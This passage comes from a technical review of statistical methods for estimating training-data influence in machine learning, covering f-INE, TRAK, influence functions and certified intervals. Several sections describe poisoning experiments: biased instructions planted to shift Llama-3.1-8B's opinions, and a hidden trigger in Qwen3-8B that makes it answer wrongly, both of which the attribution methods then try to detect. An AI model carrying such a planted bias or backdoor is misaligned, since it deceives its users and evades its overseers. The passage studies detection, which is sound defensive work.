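where $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share $u$ of its area. Panda and colleagues call $\mu$ the Gaussian influence and let its sign show the direction of the effect.

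Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing the murky picture shifts its mean by 0.1. Then $\mu = 1$. A test with a 5% false alarm rate misses the removal 74% of the time, and the formula recovers the score as $1.645 - 0.643 \approx 1.0$. For other values of $\mu$, the test performs as follows:

| $\mu$ | Removals detected at a 5% false alarm rate | Correct guesses when both cases are equally likely |
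|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 60% |
| 1 | 26% | 69% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 3 | 91% | 93% |

The score is easy to interpret when the two distributions differ only by a shift. If removing a picture changes the spread, there is no single $\mu$. In an earlier example, the classifier's margin had a mean of 1 whether or not the picture was in the training set, but its standard deviation was 2 with the picture and 0.5 without it. A test that rejects the null when the margin exceeds a threshold gives $\mu = 0$ for a threshold of 1, $\mu = 3$ for a threshold of −1 and $\mu = -3$ for a threshold of 3. Thresholds further from 1 give values of $\mu$ further from 0.

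### From one step to the whole run

Panda and colleagues justify the Gaussian family with two theorems adapted from *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The composition theorem bounds the influence over a whole training run by combining the influences at each step. If $S$ has Gaussian influence $\mu_i$ at step $i$, its influence over $k$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_k^2},$$

which is $\mu\sqrt{k}$ when all the steps are equal. A picture with an influence of 0.1 at each of 100 steps therefore has a total influence of at most 1.

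The true influence can be much lower than the bound. The bound applies to a tester who sees the model after every step, but the engineer sees only the final output, and later training may have erased the effect of earlier steps. The bound also ignores the sign of each step's effect. If a picture helps at half of the steps and does equal harm at the others, the effects may cancel in the final model, but the bound still adds their squares.

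Under the limit theorem, the combined trade-off curve approaches a Gaussian one as the number of steps grows. Each step gives a little evidence for or against the presence of $S$, and the sum of many small, independent pieces of evidence approximately follows a bell curve. The theorem requires each step's curve to be symmetric between the two hypotheses. It also requires the total evidence to converge to a finite value while every step's contribution shrinks to zero.

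Private training can meet these conditions because it adds random noise to every update. Ordinary training adds no noise, which leaves a gap in the proof that Panda and colleagues don't address. A batch that contains the murky picture will usually produce an update that no other batch could. Anyone who saw that update would know for certain that the picture was in the data, so the theorem's measure of evidence is infinite for that step.

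Even when the conditions hold, the theorem gives the shape of the bound, not of the actual curve, so it doesn't support Panda and colleagues' conclusion that a single number fully describes influence in machine learning. A model trained in thousands of small steps can still behave like the $d_2$ example, with a large effect in a tenth of runs and none in the rest. Even in privacy research, the Gaussian curve isn't the only candidate, and *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) looks for other standard curves.

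### The single-run algorithm

Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs with $S$ and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead collects one pair of values per epoch from a single run. It uses gradient similarity, the dot product of the query's gradient and a training example's gradient. This product times the learning rate is approximately how much a training step on the example would lower the query's loss.

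In its first stage, the algorithm repeats these steps for each of $T$ epochs:

1. Train the main model for one epoch on the full dataset, including $S$. Do the same for an auxiliary model with different starting parameters.
2. Draw two random batches from the data without $S$, and add $S$ to one of them.
3. For the main model, average the gradient similarity over the batch with $S$ to get $O_t$, and over the batch without it to get $O'_t$.
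4. For the auxiliary model, average it over the batch with $S$ to get $\hat O_t$, and subtract this from both $O_t$ and $O'_t$.

In the second stage, the algorithm tries many thresholds between the smallest and largest of these differences. For each threshold, $\alpha$ is the share of with-$S$ values at or above it, and $\beta$ is the share of without-$S$ values at or below it. The algorithm uses the formula for $\mu$ to convert each pair of error rates into a score, then returns the score with the largest magnitude.

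The computation scales with the number of epochs, examples and parameters as it does for TracIn, an older method that sums gradient similarities over saved checkpoints. The auxiliary model requires a second training run, which brings the total to two rather than hundreds.

However, both models train on $S$ in every epoch. The definition compares models trained with and without the murky picture, but the algorithm compares batches with and without it in models that have already learned from it. Any effect the picture had on the parameters therefore influences both groups of values.

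### Mislabelled digits and poisoned instructions

Panda and colleagues first tested whether f-INE finds mislabelled images. They mislabelled 20% of the images in MNIST and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, which should be high for a mislabelled image. Averaged over the ranking, f-INE found only 0.05% more of the mislabelled images than TracIn, but 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK, another gradient-based method. On CIFAR-10, it again did about as well as TracIn, and beat influence functions by 14.04% and TRAK by 10.21%. Since f-INE and TracIn start from the same gradient similarities, the hypothesis test seems to add almost nothing on this task.

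The gain was larger for a language model. Panda and colleagues started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 example instructions and responses. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they added 50 instructions whose responses were subtly negative about the topic. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result and measured its opinions with ten two-choice questions per topic. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on the clean data.

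They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these answers and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned Biden instructions, or about 30 of the 50. The top 20% of the LESS ranking contained 44%, or 22, and a random ranking would find 20%. If these were two separate samples of 50, the difference between f-INE and LESS would be about 1.6 standard errors. Both methods ranked the same instructions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. f-INE also did better at other cutoffs and on the abortion data. But cleaning this dataset with f-INE would still require reading more than 200 examples to find those 30.

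### An effect size without an interval

Panda and colleagues say that $\mu$ has a clear statistical interpretation as the power of a test at a given false alarm rate, which is true of the quantity they define. The number their algorithm returns is an effect size, a shift measured in units of the standard deviation between runs. It comes with neither a p-value nor a confidence interval, so it does not by itself establish statistical significance.

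Training more runs doesn't change the true $\mu$, but it strengthens the evidence that $\mu$ isn't zero. The earlier power calculation for leave-one-out retraining used an effect with $\mu = 0.1$, which needed 1,570 runs per group. An effect with $\mu = 1$ would need only 16.

Privacy auditors already have a way to compute the missing interval. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) uses Clopper-Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion, to set upper limits on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then puts these into the formula to get a lower confidence bound on $\mu$. Suppose the engineer trains 100 classifiers with the murky picture and 100 without it, chooses a threshold in advance, and counts 10 false alarms and 40 misses, which gives an estimate of $\mu = 1.53$. With 97.5% confidence for each, the upper limits are 0.176 for $\alpha$ and 0.503 for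 $\beta$, so $\mu$ is at least 0.92 with 95% confidence.

This calculation needs independent runs, but the f-INE algorithm gets its 100 values from 100 points along the same run. These values can vary much less or much more than the outputs of 100 separately trained models.

### Dependence within one run

Panda and colleagues recognise that values from successive epochs are not independent and take two steps to reduce the dependence. First, because the query's loss tends to fall throughout training, they use gradient similarity, which measures the change in loss and removes a steady trend. Second, they subtract the auxiliary model's values to remove fluctuations that both models share.

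These steps reduce the dependence between values but may not remove it. If consecutive values still have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, 100 values estimate the average about as precisely as 11 independent ones. Even independent values would come from only one pair of models, so they wouldn't measure how the picture's effect varies between runs.

The subtraction also creates a difference between the two groups, which Panda and colleagues don't discuss but which follows from their printed algorithm. The main model's with-$S$ value and the auxiliary value come from the same batch, so part of the batch noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This doesn't happen for the without-$S$ value, which comes from a different batch. Suppose the two models' averages on the same batch have a correlation of 0.75. The without-$S$ differences then have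 twice the standard deviation of the with-$S$ differences, even if $S$ is an ordinary picture with no special influence. At two standard deviations of the narrower group, this alone gives a score of 1 in magnitude. An easy fix is to compute a separate auxiliary value for each batch.

One-run privacy audits avoid the independence problem by using separate coin flips. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included, and a high share of correct guesses gives a valid lower bound on the privacy loss. The flips are independent even though all the canaries share one model. f-INE includes $S$ in every epoch, so it has no coin flips to rely on. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) criticises earlier audits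 for a similar mistake, which was to use one model for several tests and assume without justification that the results were independent.

### The largest score over all thresholds

Taking the largest score over many thresholds pushes the result away from zero. Suppose each group has 100 values and $S$ has no influence. If one with-$S$ value and three without-$S$ values lie above a high threshold, the score is

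$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(0.99) - \Phi^{-1}(0.97) = 2.33 - 1.88 \approx 0.45.$$

When there is no difference between the groups, the four highest of the 200 values still split three to one or four to zero about 60% of the time. Clopper-Pearson limits for the counts of 1 and 3 give a lower bound of −0.90 on $\mu$, so these data are not evidence of influence.

Auditors are also tempted to report the best threshold. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that fixing the threshold in advance keeps the Clopper-Pearson bound valid, though a poor choice can make it loose. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) nevertheless reports the largest bound from a search over different numbers of guesses. If the models are trained independently, the engineer can account for the search with a permutation test. She shuffles the labels "with" and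 "without" many times, finds the largest score for each shuffle, and checks how often it is at least as large as the largest score under the real labels.

A worse problem is that extreme thresholds can produce infinite scores. Unless the two groups have the same highest value, only one group has values above a threshold set between their two maximums. At that threshold, one of the error rates is exactly 0 or 1, which makes the score infinite. If the algorithm tried every possible threshold, it would therefore return infinity for almost every example, influential or not. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the same problem in auditing, where a single correct detection with no false alarms implies an infinite privacy loss but isn't statistically significant.

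Panda and colleagues report finite scores, but they don't explain how they handle empty tails. Their code might skip such thresholds, use a grid too coarse to reach them, or replace zero with a small number. Anyone who uses it should check, because the choice can determine the score. Suppose five of the 100 without-$S$ values lie above a threshold that no with-$S$ value reaches:

| Value used in place of $\alpha = 0$ | Score |
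|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 1.45 |
| 0.0001 | 2.07 |
| 0.000001 | 3.11 |

The Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the same counts is −0.34.

This affects the main example in the paper. One poisoned instruction asks for a story about Biden's childhood, and the response ends by doubting his message of unity. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and placed it in the top 10%, while LESS scored it 0.04 and missed it. Panda and colleagues explain that the two groups had similar means, but the without-$S$ values had a long right tail that contained no with-$S$ values. With 100 values per group and no empty tail, a score of 2.64 would require almost separate groups, with only about nine values in each on the wrong side of the threshold. The reported score therefore probably depends on how the code treats zero. The tail is also unexpected because it comes from batches that exclude the poisoned instruction.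 Unless the labels are swapped, other training data sometimes had an unusually high gradient similarity to the test questions.

### Stable scores and accurate scores

The best evidence for f-INE is that its scores change little between runs. On a poster for the paper, Panda and colleagues compare the sets of influential examples that each method selects under different seeds. They measure overlap as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged over pairs of runs. The overlap was 0.938 for f-INE, 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. When they swapped the order of two MNIST images, the score of one fell from 9.86 to 3.87 with TracIn, but only from 2.76 to 2.44 with f-INE.

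This stability is useful for choosing data for future runs, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Ranking pictures by brightness, for example, would be perfectly stable but wouldn't measure their influence. TracIn's selections were much less stable than f-INE's in this test, yet TracIn found mislabelled digits equally well.

On the language model, Panda and colleagues measured stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an example's scores over three seeds divided by the absolute value of their mean. Its average over the full dataset was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. But the same spread in scores gives a lower coefficient when their mean is farther from zero. If an example's scores are −0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the coefficient is 1.7. Adding 1 to each score lowers it to 0.017 without making the scores more informative. LESS averages similarities that can be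 close to zero, while f-INE searches for the threshold with the most extreme score, so part of the 64% reduction may come from this difference in scale. Comparing how consistently each method ranks examples across seeds would avoid this problem.

The engineer could test the scores' accuracy more directly on a small dataset. This would involve training a few hundred models with and without each of 20 randomly chosen pictures, estimating $\mu$ from the final outputs at a threshold fixed in advance, and comparing these estimates with the single-run scores. Panda and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unknown how closely the f-INE score tracks the influence they define.

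## TRAK and influence functions: approximation error and certified intervals

Gradient formulas avoid retraining, but repeating the calculation doesn't reveal their approximation error. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the most widely used of these methods. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each of TRAK's steps adds.

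### How TRAK works

Suppose the engineer wants to score all the training pictures for the misclassified dog photograph. TRAK measures the classifier's output as the log-odds of the right label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Treat the output on each picture as a linear function of the $d$ parameters near their trained values. The gradient $g_i$ of that output then acts as the picture's features in a regression.
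2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix $S$ that compresses it from $d$ numbers to $k$, giving $\phi_i = S^\top g_i$.
3. Use a formula from regression to approximate the effect of leaving out one picture without refitting.
4. Repeat this for several trained models, average the results, and set small scores to zero.

For one model, the third step gives

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\dot\ell_i\,\phi_q^\top A^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad A = \sum_j \ddot\ell_j\,\phi_j\phi_j^\top, \qquad h_i = \ddot\ell_i\,\phi_i^\top A^{-1}\phi_i.$$

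Here $\dot\ell_i$ and $\ddot\ell_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss on picture $i$ with respect to the model's output, and $\phi_q$ is the query's compressed gradient. A negative score means the picture was helping, because removing it lowers the log-odds of the right label. The *leverage* $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the fit at picture $i$ depends on that picture itself.

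Park and colleagues dropped the denominator and the $\ddot\ell_j$ weights because they made little difference in practice. The denominator rarely matters because the leverages add up to only $k$. With $k = 2{,}000$ and 50,000 pictures, the average leverage is 0.04, so dividing by 0.96 changes a typical score by about 4%.

### Which steps cause the errors

Tong and colleagues compare an easy case, in which the query is the removed training example itself, with one in which the query is unrelated to the training data. They derive how the effects and errors scale with the number of examples $n$ and the length $\|\beta^*\|$ of the true parameter vector, leaving out logarithmic and similar small factors:

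| Quantity | Query is the removed example | Unrelated query |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$ | $\|\beta^*\|/n$ |
| Error from linearising | $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$ | $\|\beta^*\|/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | $\|\beta^*\|^2/n^{3/2}$ | $\|\beta^*\|/n^{3/2}$ |
| Factor by which projection shrinks the score | $k/d$ | $\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The error from linearising can be as large as the effect, and more data doesn't reduce it relative to the effect. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no further error. Projection shrinks large effects more than small ones. If $k$ is 1% of $d$, an example's score on itself falls to about 1% of its original size, while scores for unrelated queries fall only to about 10%. To distinguish these scores, $k$ has to be much larger than $d/\|\beta^*\|^2$.

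Tong and colleagues checked this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. The last column is the 5th percentile of the large effects divided by the 95th percentile of the small ones. A value below 1 means the two groups overlap noticeably.

| Calculation | Query is the removed example, 5th to 95th percentile | Unrelated query, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual retraining | 0.111 to 0.607 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
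| Linearised model | 0.180 to 1.088 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With leave-one-out formula | 0.180 to 1.086 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of $d$ | 0.135 to 0.755 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 0.081 to 0.480 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.042 to 0.240 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.012 to 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearising raised the estimates of the large effects by 60–80%, and projection then lowered them. The two errors roughly cancel, by coincidence, at a projection dimension somewhere between 50% and 75% of $d$.

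Approximation preserves the ranking of training examples better than the magnitudes of their influence, but it does not preserve the exact order. On CIFAR-10, Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters and ranked 100 training images for each of 100 test images. The linearised model identified the same most influential image as retraining for 74% of the test images. With projection to 1,350, 900 and 450 dimensions, this fell to 68%, 44% and 26%. At 450 dimensions, about 34% of the estimated top ten images were in the true top ten, compared with 10% for random guessing.

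Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK reliably separates highly influential examples from weak ones if $k$ is large enough. The proof applies to training examples that are identical to the query or strongly correlated with it, so it is good evidence that TRAK can find near-copies of the dog photograph, but weaker evidence that it can correctly rank a thousand loosely related pictures. The main theorems also assume fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern networks.

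### More models, more confidence in the wrong value

Averaging TRAK scores over models reduces the noise from seeds and projections but leaves the bias. Suppose removing the murky picture changes the log-odds by 0.10 on average, while TRAK's scores average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between models. The engineer reports a 95% interval around the mean score:

| Models | Width of interval | Chance that it contains 0.10 |
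|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.044 | 85% |
| 25 | ±0.020 | 48% |
| 100 | ±0.010 | 2% |

All three intervals are valid for 0.08, the average TRAK score. As estimates of the retraining effect, they get worse with every added model.

The usual way of averaging adds another bias. TRAK averages $\dot\ell_i$ over models, averages the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages. Suppose the factors are 0.2 and 1 in one model and 0.8 and 3 in another. The single-model scores are 0.2 and 2.4, which average 1.3, but the product of the averages is $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$. Tong and colleagues show that the gap equals the covariance between the factors, which doesn't generally disappear as the number of models grows. An interval built from the ordinary standard error of the single-model scores is therefore centred on a different number from the one TRAK reports. Resampling whole models and recomputing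 the product each time would give a suitable interval for the reported score, though not for the effect of retraining.

Averaging can still improve the ranking. If each model has its own random projection and the engineer averages the complete scores, the random scores of unrelated pictures partly cancel. The product of $k$ and the number of models then has to meet the requirement, instead of $k$ alone.

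If the engineer has some models trained on random subsets, she can also remove the bias by using the TRAK scores, with their signs reversed, as the coefficients in the corrected surrogate estimator described earlier. The estimator's interval for the average marginal effect stays valid even if the TRAK scores are poor.

### Why influence functions underestimate removals

The influence function uses the curvature of the full training loss to approximate the effect of removing an example. But the example contributes to that curvature, and removing it reduces the curvature, so the actual change is usually larger than predicted.

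For example, the average of 0, 0, 0 and 8 is 2, and removing the 8 lowers it to 0, a change of −2. The influence function predicts a change of $-(8-2)/4 = -1.5$. Each number has a leverage of 1/4, and dividing the prediction by $1 - 1/4$ gives exactly −2.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to machine-learning models. For logistic regression, they divide each influence score by $1-h_i$, where

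$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the example's features, $\hat y_i$ is its predicted probability, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. Without regularisation, the average leverage is $d/n$, so the correction matters most when there are nearly as many parameters as examples. These are four of the datasets they used, with the correction for an example of average leverage calculated from their sizes:

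| Dataset | Parameters $d$ | Examples $n$ | $d/n$ | Correction $1/(1-d/n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| Spam (Enron) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | 4.91 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins used mild regularisation, which lowers these corrections somewhat. They removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, chosen at random or for their similarity, and refitted the model each time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the resulting changes, while the rescaled predictions were close to the actual changes on nearly every dataset. Rescaling was less accurate on the environmental sounds and on the smallest samples of film reviews.

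If all examples have similar leverage, the influence function is wrong by a constant factor but still ranks them correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why earlier researchers found accurate rankings but inaccurate magnitudes. When leverages differ, correcting the scores can change the ranking. For example, a picture with a score of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a corrected score of 1.11, which is lower than the corrected score of 1.6 for a picture with a score of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5. On the cat and dog pictures, ordinary influence functions did not put the removed groups in the right order.

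The correction handles each example's effect on the curvature separately, so it can fail for groups. For example, the average of 0, 0, 8 and 8 falls by 4 if both eights are removed, but the influence function predicts a fall of 2 and the corrected version predicts 2.67. For linear regression on random data, Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that interactions between removed examples stay small when the number removed is well below $n/\sqrt d$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, that limit is 200. A comparable earlier guarantee for influence functions covers at most about $n/d^2$ removals, which is less than one here.

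The experiments cover only logistic regression on fixed features. Rescaling a neural network's influence scores would correct the curvature in the formula, but it wouldn't account for training noise or for the difference between adjusting a trained model and training from scratch.

### A different question or a worse answer

When two methods rank the training data differently, at least one may be inaccurate, or they may be estimating different quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate these explanations. They started with a logistic regression on small images of clothing, where they could compute the effects almost exactly and without training noise. They then varied the measured output, the change to the data and the way the model responds, one at a time. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

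| Change in the question | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Query loss to margin over the strongest rival class | 0.747 |
| Query loss to score of the right class (its logit) | 0.408 |
| Removing an example to adding a weight of 0.00001 to it | 0.980 |
| Removing an example to adding a weight of 0.1 to it | 0.771 |
| One gradient step on the example to five steps | 0.957 |
| One gradient step to refitting the model, by influence function | 0.043 |

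The last row matters most for comparing methods. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities, estimates something close to the effect of extra training steps. An influence function estimates a different quantity, so low agreement between the two is not evidence that either is inaccurate.

Li and colleagues also measured approximation error by keeping the question fixed. The first-order formulas became less accurate as the gradient step or the added weight grew, because the model moved farther from the point of linearisation.

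They report similar patterns for a small neural network on CIFAR-10, where $\tau$ between removing an example and adding a weight of 0.001 was −0.05. This figure probably reflects a flaw in the comparison. The two methods gave the same sign for only 5% of examples, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. If the network had not finished training, both procedures would move it in the same direction whichever example they changed. Reversing the sign for one of them, as the comparison requires, would then make the signs disagree for almost every example.

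The choice of output also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and used average precision to measure how well attribution methods detected the wrong labels. Random guessing scores about 0.20 and perfect detection scores 1. TracIn scored 0.349 with the loss as the output and 0.602 with the correct class's logit. Switching from the loss to the logit lowered an influence function's score from 0.535 to 0.421.

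In another test, they trained the language model Qwen3-8B on data with a hidden trigger that made it answer certain questions wrongly. TracIn's average precision for finding the poisoned examples was 0.481 using the loss on the whole response and 0.872 using the logit of the answer. Removing the top 10% of examples ranked by the answer logit and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing all the poisoned examples directly. TRAK did poorly with every output, with an average precision of at most 0.193, compared with 0.105 for random guessing. These experiments tested usefulness for a task and did not measure the effect of each example separately.

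### Errors along the training run

Trajectory methods, which follow the recorded training run, don't assume that training has converged, but they add errors of their own. Deng and colleagues divide these errors into a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximation within the formula, and small differences from hardware and rounding. They found that the rounding error, which also affects retraining, is small.

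Their formula for the AdamW update rule, which greatly improved the scores for GPT-2, also helped with the larger language model Llama 3.2-1B. Its success depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Rank correlation, formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

On two small networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when the batch came near the end of training, where little error has time to build up.

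Deng and colleagues also derive a quantity that estimates, without retraining, how large each example's error is likely to be. Its rank correlation with the true size of the error in the estimated parameter change was 0.83 to 0.89. The engineer could use it to decide which scores to check by retraining. It ranks the errors but doesn't give their size on the query's output, so it isn't a margin of error.

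Settings other than the learning rate can also change the scores. TRAK's ranking depends on $k$, and stronger regularisation makes influence functions more accurate by lowering leverage. Changing the learning rate or the regularisation also changes the trained model, so part of any difference in scores may be real, whereas changing $k$ affects only the calculation. Recomputing the scores with several values of $k$ shows how much they depend on it, but the range of results isn't a confidence interval, because the values of $k$ are not a random sample and all of the scores share the error from linearising.

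### Certified intervals

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, attach a different kind of interval to TRAK scores. They ask how far a score could move if the training data had been slightly different. The permitted changes are all data distributions $P'$ within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the actual training data $P_n$:

$$W_1(P', P_n) \le \varepsilon.$$

This version of the Wasserstein distance is the share of the data that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. If one picture out of 50,000 moves by 100, the Wasserstein distance is $100/50{,}000 = 0.002$.

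The TRAK score in this analysis is $\phi_q^\top C^{-1}\phi_i$, where $C$ is the average of $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ over the training data plus a small constant on the diagonal. Changing the data changes $C$, and the interval is

$$\phi_q^\top C^{-1}\phi_i \;\pm\; \varepsilon L,$$

where $L$ limits how sensitive the score is to moving data. With ordinary distance between gradients, $L$ is enormous. Gradients vary very little in some directions, and $C^{-1}$ magnifies any movement in those directions. Li and colleagues instead measure distance after rescaling the gradients so that they vary equally in all directions. If $s_j = \phi_j^\top C^{-1}\phi_j$ is the squared length of a rescaled gradient, they prove that

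$$L \le 2\sqrt{s_q}\,\sqrt{s_i}\,\max_j\sqrt{s_j}.$$

A test on CIFAR-10 used a pretrained network and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. The constant fell from about 77 million to 1.01 million. The ranking of a pair is certified if the two intervals don't overlap. The new distance certified 68.7% of pairs, and ordinary distance certified none.

The two percentages measure protection against different data changes, because a radius of 0.001 doesn't permit the same changes under ordinary distance as it does after rescaling. Rescaling makes movement in the directions that disturb the scores most count as longer, so the same radius permits less of it. Under ordinary distance, the result also depends on units, since multiplying every gradient by 100 makes $L$ about 100 times smaller without changing the model.

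Li and colleagues don't state the radius next to the 68.7%, but a rough calculation from their formulas suggests it was tiny. The rescaled gradients have a typical length of at most $\sqrt{5{,}130} \approx 72$, and typical scores between different pictures are also at most about 72. The gradients of two unrelated pictures are then about 100 apart, so removing one of 50,000 pictures corresponds to a radius of about 0.002. Multiplying this radius by the constant of 1.01 million gives an interval of ±2,000 around scores that are usually below 72. If that constant is typical, certifying most pairs requires a radius too small to cover the deletion of a single average picture.

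Unlike a confidence interval, a certificate describes the worst case among the permitted changes and has no probability attached. It does not account for the random seed. For networks, the bound is approximate because the calculation ignores second-order effects and keeps every gradient fixed as the data shift, whereas retraining on the shifted data would change the gradients.

Most importantly, the certificate does not bound the difference between the score and the effect of retraining. Suppose removing the murky picture would change the log-odds by 0.40, but projection has shrunk its score to 0.04. A certified interval from 0.03 to 0.05 can correctly describe how the score responds to shifts in the data and still be far from the true effect.

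For convex models, Li and colleagues claim that a related interval contains the leave-one-out influence. Removing an example can be seen as gradually lowering its weight from 1 to 0. The total effect is essentially the average of the influence functions along that path, apart from a scaling factor. If the radius is large enough to include every dataset on the path, the interval should contain this average. The claim requires second-order errors to be negligible, and they report no experiment that tests it. It doesn't extend to their intervals for neural networks.

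Even without the certificate, $s_j$ can help find mislabelled training examples. Li and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the 20% of images with the largest $s_j$ included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones. This is unsurprising, because they computed $s_j$ from gradients of the loss, which are large when the model assigns the label a low probability.

### Daunce and the word "uncertainty"

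Daunce ("data attribution through uncertainty estimation") uses a model's uncertainty to calculate influence scores, not to give error bars for them. It fine-tunes several slightly perturbed copies of a model and measures whether the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together across the copies. The covariance between the two losses is the attribution score.

That score has its own sampling error. With 100 independent copies, the correlation between two unrelated losses would typically differ from zero by about 0.1 by chance. The engineer could estimate this error by resampling the copies, but the resulting interval would be for the covariance, not for the effect of retraining without the example.

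## Testing whether the most influential examples are unusually influential

Every attribution method ranks some example first, and every dataset has some small group whose removal changes the model most. A large maximum influence is therefore not enough to show that an example or group is unusual. The engineer also needs to know how large the maximum would be in an ordinary dataset.

### The largest of many noise scores

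Suppose the engineer scores 100,000 training pictures, none of which has any effect, and the scores are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The chance that one score exceeds a high value $t$ is at most about $e^{-t^2/2}$, so on average at most about $n e^{-t^2/2}$ of $n$ scores exceed it. This bound equals one at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is a rough formula for the expected maximum. For 100,000 scores, the formula gives 4.8, but the expected maximum is about 4.4 because the true chance is several times smaller than $e^{-t^2/2}$.

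| Number of scores | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Exact expected maximum | Value the maximum exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

A top score of 4 among 100,000 scores is unremarkable, because about three should exceed 4 by chance, and the maximum would fall below 4 only 4% of the time.

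Searching for sets makes the problem much worse. The ten largest of the 100,000 noise scores add up to about 39. The sum for ten pictures chosen at random has a standard deviation of 3.2, so an engineer who ignored the search would report an effect twelve standard deviations from zero.

The largest influence can be large even without training noise. In ordinary regression, for example, the effect of removing an observation can be calculated exactly, and some observation still has the largest effect. The question is then whether that effect is larger than we would expect from natural variation between observations. Most research on this question concerns regression.

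### Finding the few observations that overturn a result

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask whether dropping a tiny share of a study's data could reverse its conclusion. Trying every subset is hopeless. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400, which would take more than 33 years at one second each. Their approximate search has four steps:

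1. Use the influence function to estimate how much each observation affects the result.
2. Sort the observations by these influences.
3. Add up the largest influences in the chosen direction until the predicted change reverses the conclusion.
4. Drop those observations and refit the model.

If refitting without the set reverses the result, the reversal is certain, however rough the approximation used to find the set. If it doesn't, removing another small set might still reverse the result.

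One of their examples is a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to the loans on business profits was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The search predicted that dropping one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and refitting without it gave 0.4, with a standard error of 3.19. Dropping 15 households gave 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign to the original estimate.

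The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so the trial had never established the sign. The statistical significance of the 7.03 also means little, because its standard error does not account for the search that chose the 15 households. The single household was still unusually influential. A typical household's influence is the standard error divided by $\sqrt{16{,}500}$, or about 0.046, and this household's was 108 times that. It accounted for about 70% of the estimate's sampling variance.

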